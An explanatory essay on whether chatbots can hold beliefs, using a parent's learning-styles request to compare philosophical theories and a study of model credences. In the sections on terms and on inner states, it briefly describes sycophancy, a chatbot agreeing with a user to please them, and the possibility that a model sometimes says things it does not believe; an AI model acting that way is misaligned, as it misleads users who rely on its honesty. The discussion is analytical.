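# Whether a language model can hold beliefs, and whether it can challenge a user's assumptions without them

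## What does it mean to say that a chatbot has no beliefs?

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to written messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. People use them to look up facts, draft letters, plan work and talk over decisions. Many of these requests rest on an assumption, which the chatbot sometimes disputes. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether chatbots believe anything.

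Suppose a parent tells a chatbot, "My daughter is a visual learner, so plan her revision around that." The chatbot replies that it has no opinions, but that matching teaching to learning styles does not improve results. If a teacher made the same point about learning styles, it would be an ordinary correction. The teacher would think the parent was mistaken and say so. The chatbot also corrects the parent, but it first denies having a view. What that denial could mean depends partly on how the chatbot produces the reply.

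### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Chalmers (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Think?*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Association, gives the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", after which the model assigns "dog" a probability above 99%.

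The model learns these probabilities from text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that the network consists of layers of connected units, and that each connection has a number called its weight. During pretraining, engineers run the network over text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the tokens that came next in the text get higher probabilities. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given the parent's message, a base model might add a second sentence in the parent's voice, or a series of answers from other parents on a forum.

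Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Engineers train it first on chosen examples of prompts and responses, which teach it the format and manners of conversation, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, pointed out that a bare model is not a conversational partner. In the simple system he described, the surrounding software places a hidden passage before the user's question. The passage introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent and gives a couple of sample questions and answers. The model then continues the text, and the most likely continuation is the agent's next line. In current chatbots, post-training produces much of this conversational behaviour, but the reply is still the continuation of a transcript in which the assistant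 has one of the parts.

The reply is generated one token at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Because the draw usually involves chance, the same message can lead to different replies. One parent might get the objection to learning styles, while another who types the same words gets a timetable of posters and colour-coded cards with no objection. This makes it risky to infer a belief from a single reply. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which tests whether talk of belief helps an observer predict what models do, therefore puts 16 different questions and decisions about each case to a model.

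The word "chatbot" is also somewhat ambiguous. Many users share one set of weights, and only the text differs between conversations. An instance is the model together with the text of one conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity that lasts as long as a conversation's thread of memory and is closer to an instance than to the abstract model or the hardware. "Chatbot" could also refer to the persona, the character in whose voice the model writes. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies the default persona of language models and how it can drift over a long conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out a view on which a mind, if there is one, would belong to the model in a given persona, since the same groups of character traits recur across conversations.

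The claim that a chatbot has no beliefs could be about the weights, one conversation or a character, and it might be true of one of these and false of another. *Where is the Mind?* describes a case in which one user credibly tells an assistant about an event that happened after its training ended, while another user credibly tells it something incompatible. If a single mind spans both conversations, it may believe both things at once, but if each instance counts separately, there is no conflict.

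### Belief, opinion and assumption

To believe something is to take it to be true. For example, a parent might believe that their daughter learns best from pictures, and this belief would show in what they ask a chatbot for. Theories of belief differ over what else is required. Some require an inner state that represents the supposed fact, while others require only that the believer behave in ways the belief would explain.

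Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. We expect a credence to affect choices as well as words. Smolin and Wilder ask whether a model holds a coherent belief at all if it gives an event a 60% probability and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds.

A credence is different from a next-token probability, though the two are easy to confuse. The 99% for "dog" measures how likely the word is to come next in a familiar sentence and doesn't measure confidence about any actual dog. Shanahan compares two prompts, one about the first person to walk on the Moon and one about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. A model will very likely continue them with "Neil Armstrong" and "the Shire". It produces both answers by the same operation, though only the Moon landing is a fact about the real world. If a chatbot has credences,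 they must be something more than the probabilities of phrases.

An opinion, in ordinary use, is a view on a matter open to dispute, so few people would call it an opinion that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. An assertion is the speech act of putting something forward as true. An actor who shouts on stage that the house is on fire says the sentence without asserting it. The chatbot's "no opinions" could mean that it takes no side on disputable matters, or that it believes nothing at all. On the narrower reading, its reply to the parent is coherent, because it can decline to take sides and still pass on a fact. But if it believes nothing, it is puzzling how it can assert anything to the parent.

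An assumption is something a user takes for granted in a question or request. In one sentence, the parent assumes that the daughter is a visual learner and that teaching designed for visual learners would help her more than other teaching. The chatbot disputes only the assumption about teaching.

A bias is a systematic tendency to judge in one direction. A parent who credited pictures for every good mark and blamed a lack of them for every bad one would be biased, and correcting a single false assumption would not remove the bias. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Training on people's preferences may encourage it. A sycophantic chatbot would give the parent the colour-coded timetable, perhaps with a compliment on knowing the child so well.

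### A factual claim and a question of value

Researchers have studied the parent's assumption about teaching for decades, but seldom with the right kind of experiment. A fair test sorts learners into types and then randomly assigns them to teaching methods, so that some visual learners and some auditory learners study from diagrams, while the rest of each group study from a recording. If the theory is right, each type will do better with its own method. The Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Styles Debunked* summarises a review by the psychologist Hal Pashler and three colleagues, who found that nearly all the studies said to support learning styles failed to meet key criteria for such a test.

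Later work has not supported the idea. In *How Common Is Belief in the Learning Styles Neuromyth*, Newton and Salvi (2020) note that reviews going back to 2004 had found no empirical evidence that matching teaching to learning styles improves learning. In *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?*, Hattie and O'Leary (2025) use 17 meta-analyses to estimate the effect of matching at d = .04, or four hundredths of a standard deviation, which is close to zero. Correlational studies look more favourable, with an average correlation of .24, but Hattie and O'Leary argue that these studies often confuse learning styles, which are supposed to be types of pupil, with learning strategies, which are things pupils do.

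The Education Endowment Foundation's *Learning styles*, a charity's guide for schools last updated in October 2025, is more cautious. It gives no figure for the effect because no study met its standards for inclusion, but it warns that restricting pupils to activities that match their reported preferences may damage their progress. Some individual experiments report gains from matching. The chatbot's "does not improve results" is therefore slightly too strong, and "there is no good evidence that it improves results" would be safer. The parent would have the same reason to drop the plan with either wording.

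The same parent might also ask whether primary schools should abolish homework. This question is partly factual too. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Homework* estimates that homework adds an average of three months' progress in primary schools and five in secondary schools. The estimate is based on 43 studies, a large share of which were not randomised or independently evaluated. But a parent could accept these figures and still want homework abolished.

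In April 2024, Poland's government barred homework in the first three years of primary school and made it optional and unmarked in the later years. In a poll from that February, cited by the journalist Anna Gmiterek-Zabłocka in Notes from Poland, 51% of Poles thought the policy was a bad idea and 44% supported it. The education minister, Barbara Nowacka, held that the place for learning is school, not home. Adam Kalbarczyk, a former headteacher, told parents that children who have spent as long at school as adults spend at work have a right to rest. Iga Kazimierczyk, an educational theorist, wants homework back, partly because it teaches regularity and a sense of duty. Better studies of how much homework helps children learn might narrow this dispute, but they can't settle how much a free afternoon is worth to a child.

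If a chatbot said that it had no opinions but that primary schools should keep homework, it would contradict itself in any ordinary sense of "opinion". On learning styles, it could defend itself by saying that it is only reporting what researchers found.

### The argument that the challenge is a pretence

Someone who takes the disclaimer at its word can turn it against everything that comes after the "but". In its bare form the argument runs:

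1. To challenge a person's view, one must hold a view that conflicts with it.
2. A chatbot holds no views.
3. So a chatbot cannot challenge a person's view, and a reply that seems to do so is a pretence.

The claim about challenging is the sincerity premise, and the claim about chatbots is the no-belief premise. If both are true, the chatbot did not challenge the parent, whatever its reply looked like. Calling the reply a pretence is a slightly stronger claim, since a pretence normally has a pretender, and it is not obvious who that would be. Anyone who wants to keep the natural description, that the chatbot questioned what the parent took for granted, has to reject one of the premises.

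The way chatbots work does not by itself establish that they have no beliefs. Shanahan wrote that a simple question-answering system "does not properly speaking have beliefs", because it cannot use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do. But he was describing a simple system of 2022, and he said he was not arguing that no system based on a language model could ever have beliefs. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring, from the fact that pretraining rewards token prediction, that a model does nothing else. They call this the redescription fallacy. The inference ignores post-training, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. A chatbot's disclaimer that it has no beliefs does not establish the premise either, because it comes out of the same process as the rest of the reply.

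The sincerity premise fits common sense. A parent who found out that a teacher had corrected them without believing the correction would feel cheated, and might say that the teacher had only pretended to disagree. But a devil's advocate argues an assigned side without believing it, and people who have had to answer one would often say that the advocate challenged them.

Whether the chatbot believes what it tells the parent is also separate from whether the advice is reliable. People sensibly consult encyclopaedias even though, as Shanahan remarks, an encyclopaedia believes nothing, and a teacher can sincerely believe in learning styles and be wrong. Usefulness is a further question, because an accurate reply may do nothing for the parent's thinking. The parent might simply swap one plan for another on the chatbot's word. A clumsier reply, even one with a mistake in it, might lead the parent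 to sit down with the daughter and watch how she actually revises.

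## Which theories of belief would count a language model as a believer?

We can't check the premise that a language model has no beliefs without an account of what a belief is, and philosophers have never agreed on one, even for people. Representationalists require an inner state, while interpretivists and dispositionalists judge by behaviour and accept almost any mechanism that produces the right kind. Sceptics about chatbot beliefs usually add a requirement, such as consciousness or contact with the world, and argue that a language model doesn't meet it.

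The chatbot told the parent that matching teaching to learning styles does not improve results (the learning-styles claim). Whether it believes this depends on the theory of belief. Under behavioural theories, there is a fair chance that it does. Representationalist theories leave the question open, and theories that require consciousness probably rule belief out.

### Beliefs as inner states

For a representationalist, the chatbot believes the learning-styles claim only if something inside the network represents that claim and functions as a belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but inconclusive evidence that they also have stable dispositions to act.

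Philosophers disagree about what makes an inner state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein take conditions from several theories and argue that language models meet them all. Informational theories require the state to carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. On Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p given that state is 1, assuming certain background conditions. Looser versions only require the state to make p more probable. A causal condition adds that the state must help produce the system's behaviour, because an observer might otherwise find information in a network that doesn't use it. Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, seems to meet both conditions. Researchers could read the board position from its internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%,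 and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to match.

Jerry Fodor also wanted representations to interact as thoughts do in ordinary reasoning. If the chatbot represents the learning-styles claim, it should use that same representation when asked about buying recordings for a son who "learns by ear". Structural theories require relations among the inner states to mirror relations among the things they stand for, much as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. The early model GPT-3 could identify south and west on a grid after being given sample answers about north and east. In teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on how it came about. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution kept those states because they helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can fill the same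 role as evolution, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error.

This is a good case that models represent something, but a weaker one that they represent the learning-styles claim, which concerns cause and effect in classrooms and denies that an effect exists. Much of the evidence comes from simpler matters such as board positions, directions and colours. Even representing the claim would not make a model a believer. A model that can write both a defence and a debunking of learning styles presumably represents what each side says, but a believer has to treat one side as right. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the proposal that a believing model would tag sentences internally as true or false and use the tags to choose its words. Researchers disagree about whether any model does this.

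A representation must also be able to misrepresent. Dretske's strict notion of information doesn't allow for this on its own, because a state can't carry the information that p when p is false. Teleosemantic theories allow for it by giving the state a function, which it can fail to perform. But it is not obvious what function training gives to the states of a language model. It may only be to predict text. Suppose that most of the pretraining text about learning styles endorses them. A state that leads the model to predict more endorsements then performs that function well, even though the endorsements are false, so pretraining would provide no standard for misrepresenting the world.

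Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that post-training matters because human feedback ties the model's output to human goals. If people rate answers partly for accuracy, training selects for states that track the facts, and a state that leads the model to endorse learning styles then fails to perform its function. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, object that models produce apparently meaningful text without post-training. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that pretraining may be enough, since a model that represents physics will be better at predicting the words of a physics textbook. Human ratings are also an unreliable standard of accuracy because they can encourage sycophancy.

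Beliefs also have to guide action consistently, and Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have them. Slight changes in wording can lead a model to behave very differently. If one parent gets the learning-styles claim and another gets the colour-coded timetable, it is hard to say that a belief guided either reply. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own fairly stable beliefs. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. On this second explanation, the chatbot has beliefs but is sometimes dishonest, and the parent could not tell from the reply alone what it believed.

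Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle the question more easily than interpretivists will. Researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model, which they can't do with a brain, though they still have much to learn about what the inner states do.

### Beliefs as patterns of behaviour

Daniel Dennett described a strategy for predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. We suppose that a thing has certain beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what would be sensible given them. Interpretivists hold that if the strategy works well enough, the thing really has those beliefs, whatever is inside it.

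Lederman and Mahowald take "well enough" to mean that an explanation in terms of beliefs should make accurate predictions across a wide range of circumstances and be easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing, since we have no separate way of finding out when the apple wants to. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might fool someone for an hour, but treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than treating it as a believer. Nobody can practically work out a language model's reply from its weights, but if a user tells the model that Lu is a professor of French history, we can suppose that it believes this and predict that it will describe Lu as someone who teaches, does research and reads French.

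If the chatbot believed the learning-styles claim, we would expect it to advise a headteacher against buying a learning-styles questionnaire, correct the theory in a pupil's psychology essay and object to a training day on visual learners. If it does most of this, an interpretivist should say that it believes the claim. If it objects only when the user already sounds doubtful, we should look for a better interpretation, perhaps that it wants to agree with people. Lederman and Mahowald allow for some hallucination and local inconsistency, since people also misspeak and misremember. On this view, a model that contradicted itself about everything would have no beliefs.

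The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each message in a giant database of possible exchanges and printing the stored reply. This is a problem for any purely behavioural test of belief, because the machine behaves like a believer but seems to believe nothing. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not machines of this kind, because they write text that does not occur in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Even if the comparison doesn't apply to chatbots, interpretivism still seems wrong to count Block's machine as a believer. An interpretivist might accept that the machine has beliefs and add that nobody could ever build a database so large.

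Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a related view that compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert means tending to act and feel in certain ways, and the brain's wiring matters only because it produces those tendencies. Similarly, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them and to feel revolted at the sight of them.

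The revulsion is a conscious experience, and Schwitzgebel counts such experiences as part of belief. Since he expects no agreement on whether advanced AI systems have any, he introduces the term belief*, with an asterisk, for a state that has the behavioural side of belief and makes no commitment about the conscious side. On his conditions, the chatbot has the belief* that matching does not improve results if it would:

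- consistently give that answer when someone asked directly;
- often bring the point up when it bore on something else, such as a revision plan;
- rarely deny the point or claim not to know;
- draw the obvious consequences, for instance that a test of the daughter's learning style would not help in choosing her lessons;
- keep these tendencies until it met evidence against the claim.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought language models did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes did the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought models did much better with common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and that this was probably enough for belief*.

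Those models are well out of date, so his examples are weak evidence about current ones. The learning-styles claim is still a harder test than the question of France's capital, because researchers reject the theory while many teachers accept it, and a model learns from the writing of both. The chatbot's disclaimer would not count against the belief, since "I have no opinions" is not a claim of ignorance about learning styles.

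### Arguments from what chatbots can do

Lederman and Mahowald also have an argument that doesn't start from a theory of belief. They describe a rival view, bibliotechnism, on which a language model has no beliefs and, like a library or a photocopier, passes on meaning that people put into its training text. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because it is causally linked to someone who used the name for him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism can also explain how new sentences have meaning. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text but would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish, so even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the data.

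New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who became involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, its training data contained no earlier use of that name for him to copy. On Saul Kripke's standard theory, a speaker who introduces a name must intend to refer to something with it. If the model has intentions, along with beliefs and desires, that would explain how the new name could refer to Robespierre.

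The user who writes the prompt may intend the new name to refer to somebody, but Lederman and Mahowald think this intention isn't needed, because the name would still refer if a random process had happened to produce the same prompt. They also doubt that a reader's interpretation is enough to make a name refer. Suppose a species of frog croaked only before wet weather, and the croak sounded like "rain". Listeners could learn something from it, but the frog would not be speaking English. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names provide some evidence that models have beliefs, though they have some sympathy with a defender of the library view who denies that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

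Even if the argument shows that a model has some beliefs, it may not show that the parent's chatbot believes the learning-styles claim. "Learning styles" is an old phrase, and researchers have made the claim many times, so a library could pass it on.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent on a par with humans. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They argue that if a system can be counted on to give right answers to many different questions about a subject, it has some knowledge of that subject, and that whatever knows something also believes it. They add that answering is an action, and that actions come with intentions and goals. They treat each of these links as a reasonable inference that strong evidence could defeat, without insisting that it holds by the nature of belief or action.

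The argument requires more than one good reply from the parent's chatbot. The chatbot must be reliable over a range of questions about how children learn, and many chatbots may well be. The more doubtful step is the observation that chatbots answer questions. In one sense a pocket calculator reliably and correctly answers questions about arithmetic, but few people conclude that it has beliefs about numbers. A sceptic can say that chatbots answer questions only in this loose sense.

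Cappelen and Dever reject the loose reading, partly because people tend to take back loose statements when challenged. Someone who says that a fridge is empty will usually take it back when reminded of the mustard, but people don't normally take back the statement that ChatGPT answered their question. Cappelen and Dever also appeal to the combination of things a chatbot does. Unlike a calculator, it corrects its mistakes, makes suggestions and gives arguments for its results. A determined sceptic can read "suggest" and "argue" loosely too, but Cappelen and Dever would attribute that response to theories that take human beings as the only model of a mind. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) makes a similar complaint about traditional philosophy, although it finds that Cappelen and Dever leave some questions unexplored.

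### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers sets aside the dispute about real belief. He says a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. A chatbot that passed the interpretivist's tests would quasi-believe the learning-styles claim, and people with different theories of belief could agree on this. An interpretivist would add that there is nothing more to believing the claim, while a representationalist would want to look inside the network before deciding whether the chatbot believes it.

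Like "belief*", the term "quasi-belief" is useful for describing and predicting chatbots, but it leaves open how well the interpretation has to fit a system's behavior. A thermostat quasi-believes that the room is cold if the standard is lenient. If the standard is strict, a chatbot that changes its advice with the parent's phrasing might have no quasi-belief about learning styles.

Someone who says that a chatbot holds no views can also accept that it has quasi-beliefs but deny that these are views. To answer this, we would need to know whether a quasi-belief can play the same role in sincere speech as a belief. The parent who felt cheated by an insincere teacher might still feel cheated on learning that the teacher had quasi-believed the correction.

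### What sceptics say is missing

Shanahan objected to attributing beliefs to a bare language model because it cannot check its words against anything. He thought it would be more appropriate to speak of belief in larger systems where a model could consult outside sources, use a camera or control a robot. Such a system could change what it said in response to what happened.

By 2026 there are many systems of this kind, including the coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe. In these, a language model breaks a job into steps, writes code, tests it and tries again when its plan fails. An agent may proceed as if a piece of code works, get an error and change course, which looks much like giving up a false belief. Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate, partly because the agent takes its goals from the user and starts each session with no memory of the last. These doubts do not seem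 decisive, since employees also take goals from instructions, and a person with severe amnesia still believes things. It is harder to dismiss their worry that the various influences on an agent's behaviour, including its training, its hidden instructions and the user's request, may not add up to one coherent set of goals.

Being able to check one thing does not give a system beliefs about everything else, and a coding agent's tests only check its code. In the parent's case, the nearest equivalent is a chatbot that searches for studies of learning styles and changes its reply if it finds a good one that contradicts it. This chatbot comes closer to meeting Shanahan's demand than one that replies from its weights alone, but it finds only more text and cannot watch the daughter revise.

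Another sceptical argument starts from how believers ought to respond to evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton holds that people ought to give up a belief when there is strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. It follows that a system has beliefs only if it can change them in response to evidence. The weights of a deployed language model stay fixed whatever a user shows it, which suggests that it has no beliefs.

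Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can learn within a conversation. If the parent pastes in a large, careful experiment in which matching worked, the chatbot can take it into account until the conversation ends. It will not remember the experiment in later conversations, but people also forget things they have learned.

The comparison with forgetting is rather generous. If a teacher accepted the new experiment every Monday and went back to the old view every Tuesday, we would wonder whether the teacher had ever changed their mind. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that, on Helton's argument, a model might have beliefs that are active at the moment but no standing beliefs, the kind a person keeps while asleep. Helton also requires the change within the conversation to be a response to evidence, so a chatbot that gave way merely because the parent insisted would not meet the condition.

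Schwitzgebel doubts that language models fully believe things, because they may not be conscious. When we ask what a friend believes, we want to know what she privately thinks and feels as well as what she will do. He concludes that an entity with no experiences could only be an in-between case of a believer. If chatbots have no experiences, the parent's chatbot does not fully believe the learning-styles claim, even if its replies are consistent. Interpretivists reject this requirement, and Lederman and Mahowald stress that a model could have beliefs on their view without being conscious. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book, partly because they doubt that the word refers to a single thing.

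Schwitzgebel himself expects the requirement to weaken in ordinary speech. People who work with a nursing robot will need to say whether it "knows" where the pills are, and few will bother to qualify the word. In time the word may change its meaning, and "Chatbots have no beliefs" could then become false even if chatbots stay the same.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies to two common kinds of sceptical argument. The first is that a chatbot's humanlike behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar cases. The second is that causes such as imitation of the training text explain the behaviour, so we have no need to suppose a mind. The paper finds both arguments powerful against the idea that chatbots have minds like ours, but not decisive against the idea that they have knowledge or beliefs. It defends the modest position that our ordinary habit of crediting chatbots with beliefs gives us some reason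 to think they have them, though evidence could overturn that reason. It recommends more caution about consciousness. Its position on belief depends on treating belief as an undemanding state that needs no experience, so it will not persuade anyone who shares Schwitzgebel's view of belief.

The table gives a rough verdict on the learning-styles claim for each approach.

| Approach | What belief requires | Does the chatbot believe the claim? |
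|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | An inner state that stands for the claim and steadily guides behaviour | Open |
| Interpretivism | Behaviour that the belief would explain well | Yes, if its replies are consistent enough |
| Schwitzgebel | Dispositions to act, reason and have experiences | Not fully, if it has no experiences; perhaps belief* |
| Cappelen and Dever | No single theory; they infer belief from reliable answers | Yes, if it is reliable on the topic |
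| Shanahan | A way of checking claims against the world | Not a bare model; a better case if it can search |
| Helton | The ability to revise in response to evidence | Perhaps, within one conversation |

### Which thing would be the believer?

If a chatbot believes something, some particular thing must have the belief. The obvious candidate is the model, since its weights store whatever it learned about learning styles. Chalmers rejects this answer, partly because a model is an abstract object that could exist without running anywhere. The hardware is concrete, but it would be an odd believer because one machine may serve many parents at once, and a single conversation may move between machines.

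*Where is the Mind?* favours the virtual instance, meaning an instance regardless of the hardware it runs on. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that each session produces a separate agent, which removes the apparent conflict between the replies the two parents received. But then "the chatbot believes that matching doesn't work" can mean only that most instances believe it, and a parent who opens a new conversation can't count on the new instance sharing that belief.

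Some services also switch models mid-conversation, for instance from a standard model to one that reasons at greater length. On the virtual instance view, a parent who asks an easy question and then a hard one may have dealt with two minds. Chalmers avoids this result by identifying the believer with the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. *Where is the Mind?* keeps to the virtual instance view even when the model changes. One reason to favour this view is that a model draws on internal states it computed for earlier words, while a different model that takes over has only the text, which it may come to agree with but did not write.

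Chalmers also considers the persona but does not favour it. The persona still has some appeal for opinions, because "I have no opinions" is a line that belongs to the assistant character. The same instance, asked to write as a teacher devoted to learning styles, will probably defend them with enthusiasm. If the instance is the believer, we have to decide which character's statements, if either's, express its beliefs. If each persona has its own beliefs, there is no conflict, but we then need some way to distinguish the devoted teacher from a character in a novel, who believes things only in the story. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the model, the hardware, the instance and the thread.

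These differences matter if the parent opens a new conversation the next day and asks whether the chatbot still thinks that matching is useless. If the believer is the model, it may well still think so, because its weights have not changed. If the believer is the instance, yesterday's has been replaced by one that has never considered the question. If the believer is the thread, the answer depends on whether the service carried anything over from the earlier conversation.

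## Do a model's answers, choices and inner workings fit the idea that it believes things?

Interpretivists look for belief in what a model does, while representationalists look for it inside the network. In simple decisions, the strongest recent models behave much as if a single degree of belief guided both their answers and their choices, whereas older and weaker models often make choices that conflict with the probabilities they state. The evidence from inside the network is patchier, because it is hard to tell whether a model represents truth or something that usually goes with it.

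### Predicting choices from a degree of belief

Someone who is fairly sure that a friend is lying might say "70%" one day and "probably" the next, and we would treat both answers as rough signs of the same belief. Smolin and Wilder treat language models in the same way. They ask a model many questions about one uncertain fact and check whether a single hidden number between 0 and 1 can account for all its answers. They interpret this number as the model's degree of belief in that fact.

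The uncertain facts come from three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second domain is Werewolf, a party game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to find them. The model reads part of a game, and the question is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, the model reads about a social science experiment with two conditions, A and B, and the question is whether the average result is higher in A.

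The model gives 16 outputs for each case. Three report how likely the fact is, as a number, as one of five probability ranges and as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 are yes-or-no decisions. One simply asks whether, for example, the patient should have a screening test. The other 12 are four decisions, each put in three ways. The prompt might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least a third, or that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or that a bet gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. For anyone who wants the best average outcome, these are the same decision, because "yes" is the better answer whenever the probability is above a third. The other three decisions have thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

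Smolin and Wilder use most of the cases to learn how each output varies with a single number, z. For a new case, they estimate z from the three reports alone and predict the 13 decisions, or estimate it from the decisions and predict the reports. They also require the chance of a "yes" to rise as z rises. Without a rule like this, a flexible enough formula could produce almost any pattern of answers from one number, and that number would not resemble a belief.

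They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable ones, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95), where guessing would get 50%. The predictions also explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' outputs. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly followed general capability. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions, though we would expect it to help if a model kept one estimate for talking and another for acting.

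For the strongest models, the predictions also carried over to unfamiliar conditions. Smolin and Wilder fitted a formula on two of the domains and two of the wordings of the decision, then applied it to the domain and wording they had left out. An observer who had only seen one of the strongest models decide about patients and experiments could predict fairly accurately how it would bet on a werewolf. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate.

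For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of z as Smolin and Wilder estimated it from all the other answers. Asking a strong model for a number is therefore a good start to finding out how confident it is. A weak model's stated probability is a poorer measure of z, and z also predicts the model's behavior less well.

### What acting on a belief looks like

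A model that gives an event a 60% probability and then turns down a 2:1 bet on it seems not to believe its own number. To see whether this is so, we can use the formula that Smolin and Wilder apply to decisions with a stated threshold:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β[logit z − logit τ]

Here Pr(a = 1) is the probability that the model says yes, and τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The slope β measures how sharply the choice responds to the gap between the belief and the threshold, and α measures a general leaning towards yes or no.

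Suppose that z = 0.6 for the claim that a patient has kidney disease. A 2:1 bet is worth taking if the probability is above one in three, so τ = 1/3. The odds are 1.5 for z and 0.5 for τ, so the logits are about 0.41 and −0.69, and their difference is 1.10. Let α = 0. If β = 4, the right-hand side is 4.39, and the model takes the bet about 99% of the time. If β = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.55, and the model takes the bet about 63% of the time.

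The 63% might look like a milder version of the same behaviour. The table shows what happens to each model as its degree of belief changes.

| Degree of belief z | Chance of taking the bet if β = 4 | Chance of taking the bet if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 32% |
| 20% | 6% | 41% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 99% | 63% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 81% |

With the steep slope, the model nearly always refuses the bet when it thinks the disease unlikely and nearly always accepts when it thinks the disease likely enough, so its belief explains its choice. With the shallow slope, it accepts almost a third of the time for a patient it thinks is probably healthy, so we can predict little about its choice from its belief. These slopes are only illustrations, but Smolin and Wilder found a similar contrast between real models. The choices of weak models rose slowly and noisily with z, while those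 of strong models came closer to changing abruptly at a threshold.

A model can also turn down the bet at 60% and still be acting on its belief. If β = 4 and α = −6, it accepts only 17% of the time when z is 0.6 but 91% of the time when z is 0.8. Such a model usually bets only when it is more than about 69% sure. Several weaker models did something like this, requiring a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet than when it was framed as a rule. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

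A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A hospital's risk calculator with an adjustable threshold would do very well on the kidney cases, and few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. Unlike the models, the calculator could not take the same instructions in ordinary words and apply them to a game of Werewolf. The models' flexibility makes belief a useful idea for predicting what they will do, so an interpretivist has good reason to count the strongest of them as believers, at least about the facts in these cases.

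The parent's question about learning styles is closest to the scientific domain. We could ask a model how likely it is that pupils taught in their preferred style would outscore other pupils, and then ask whether a school should pay for a scheme that matches teaching to those styles. But Smolin and Wilder tested one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts, not conversations with someone who has already made up their mind. In such a conversation, a tendency to please the user could make the model's reply differ from its answer to a neutral question.

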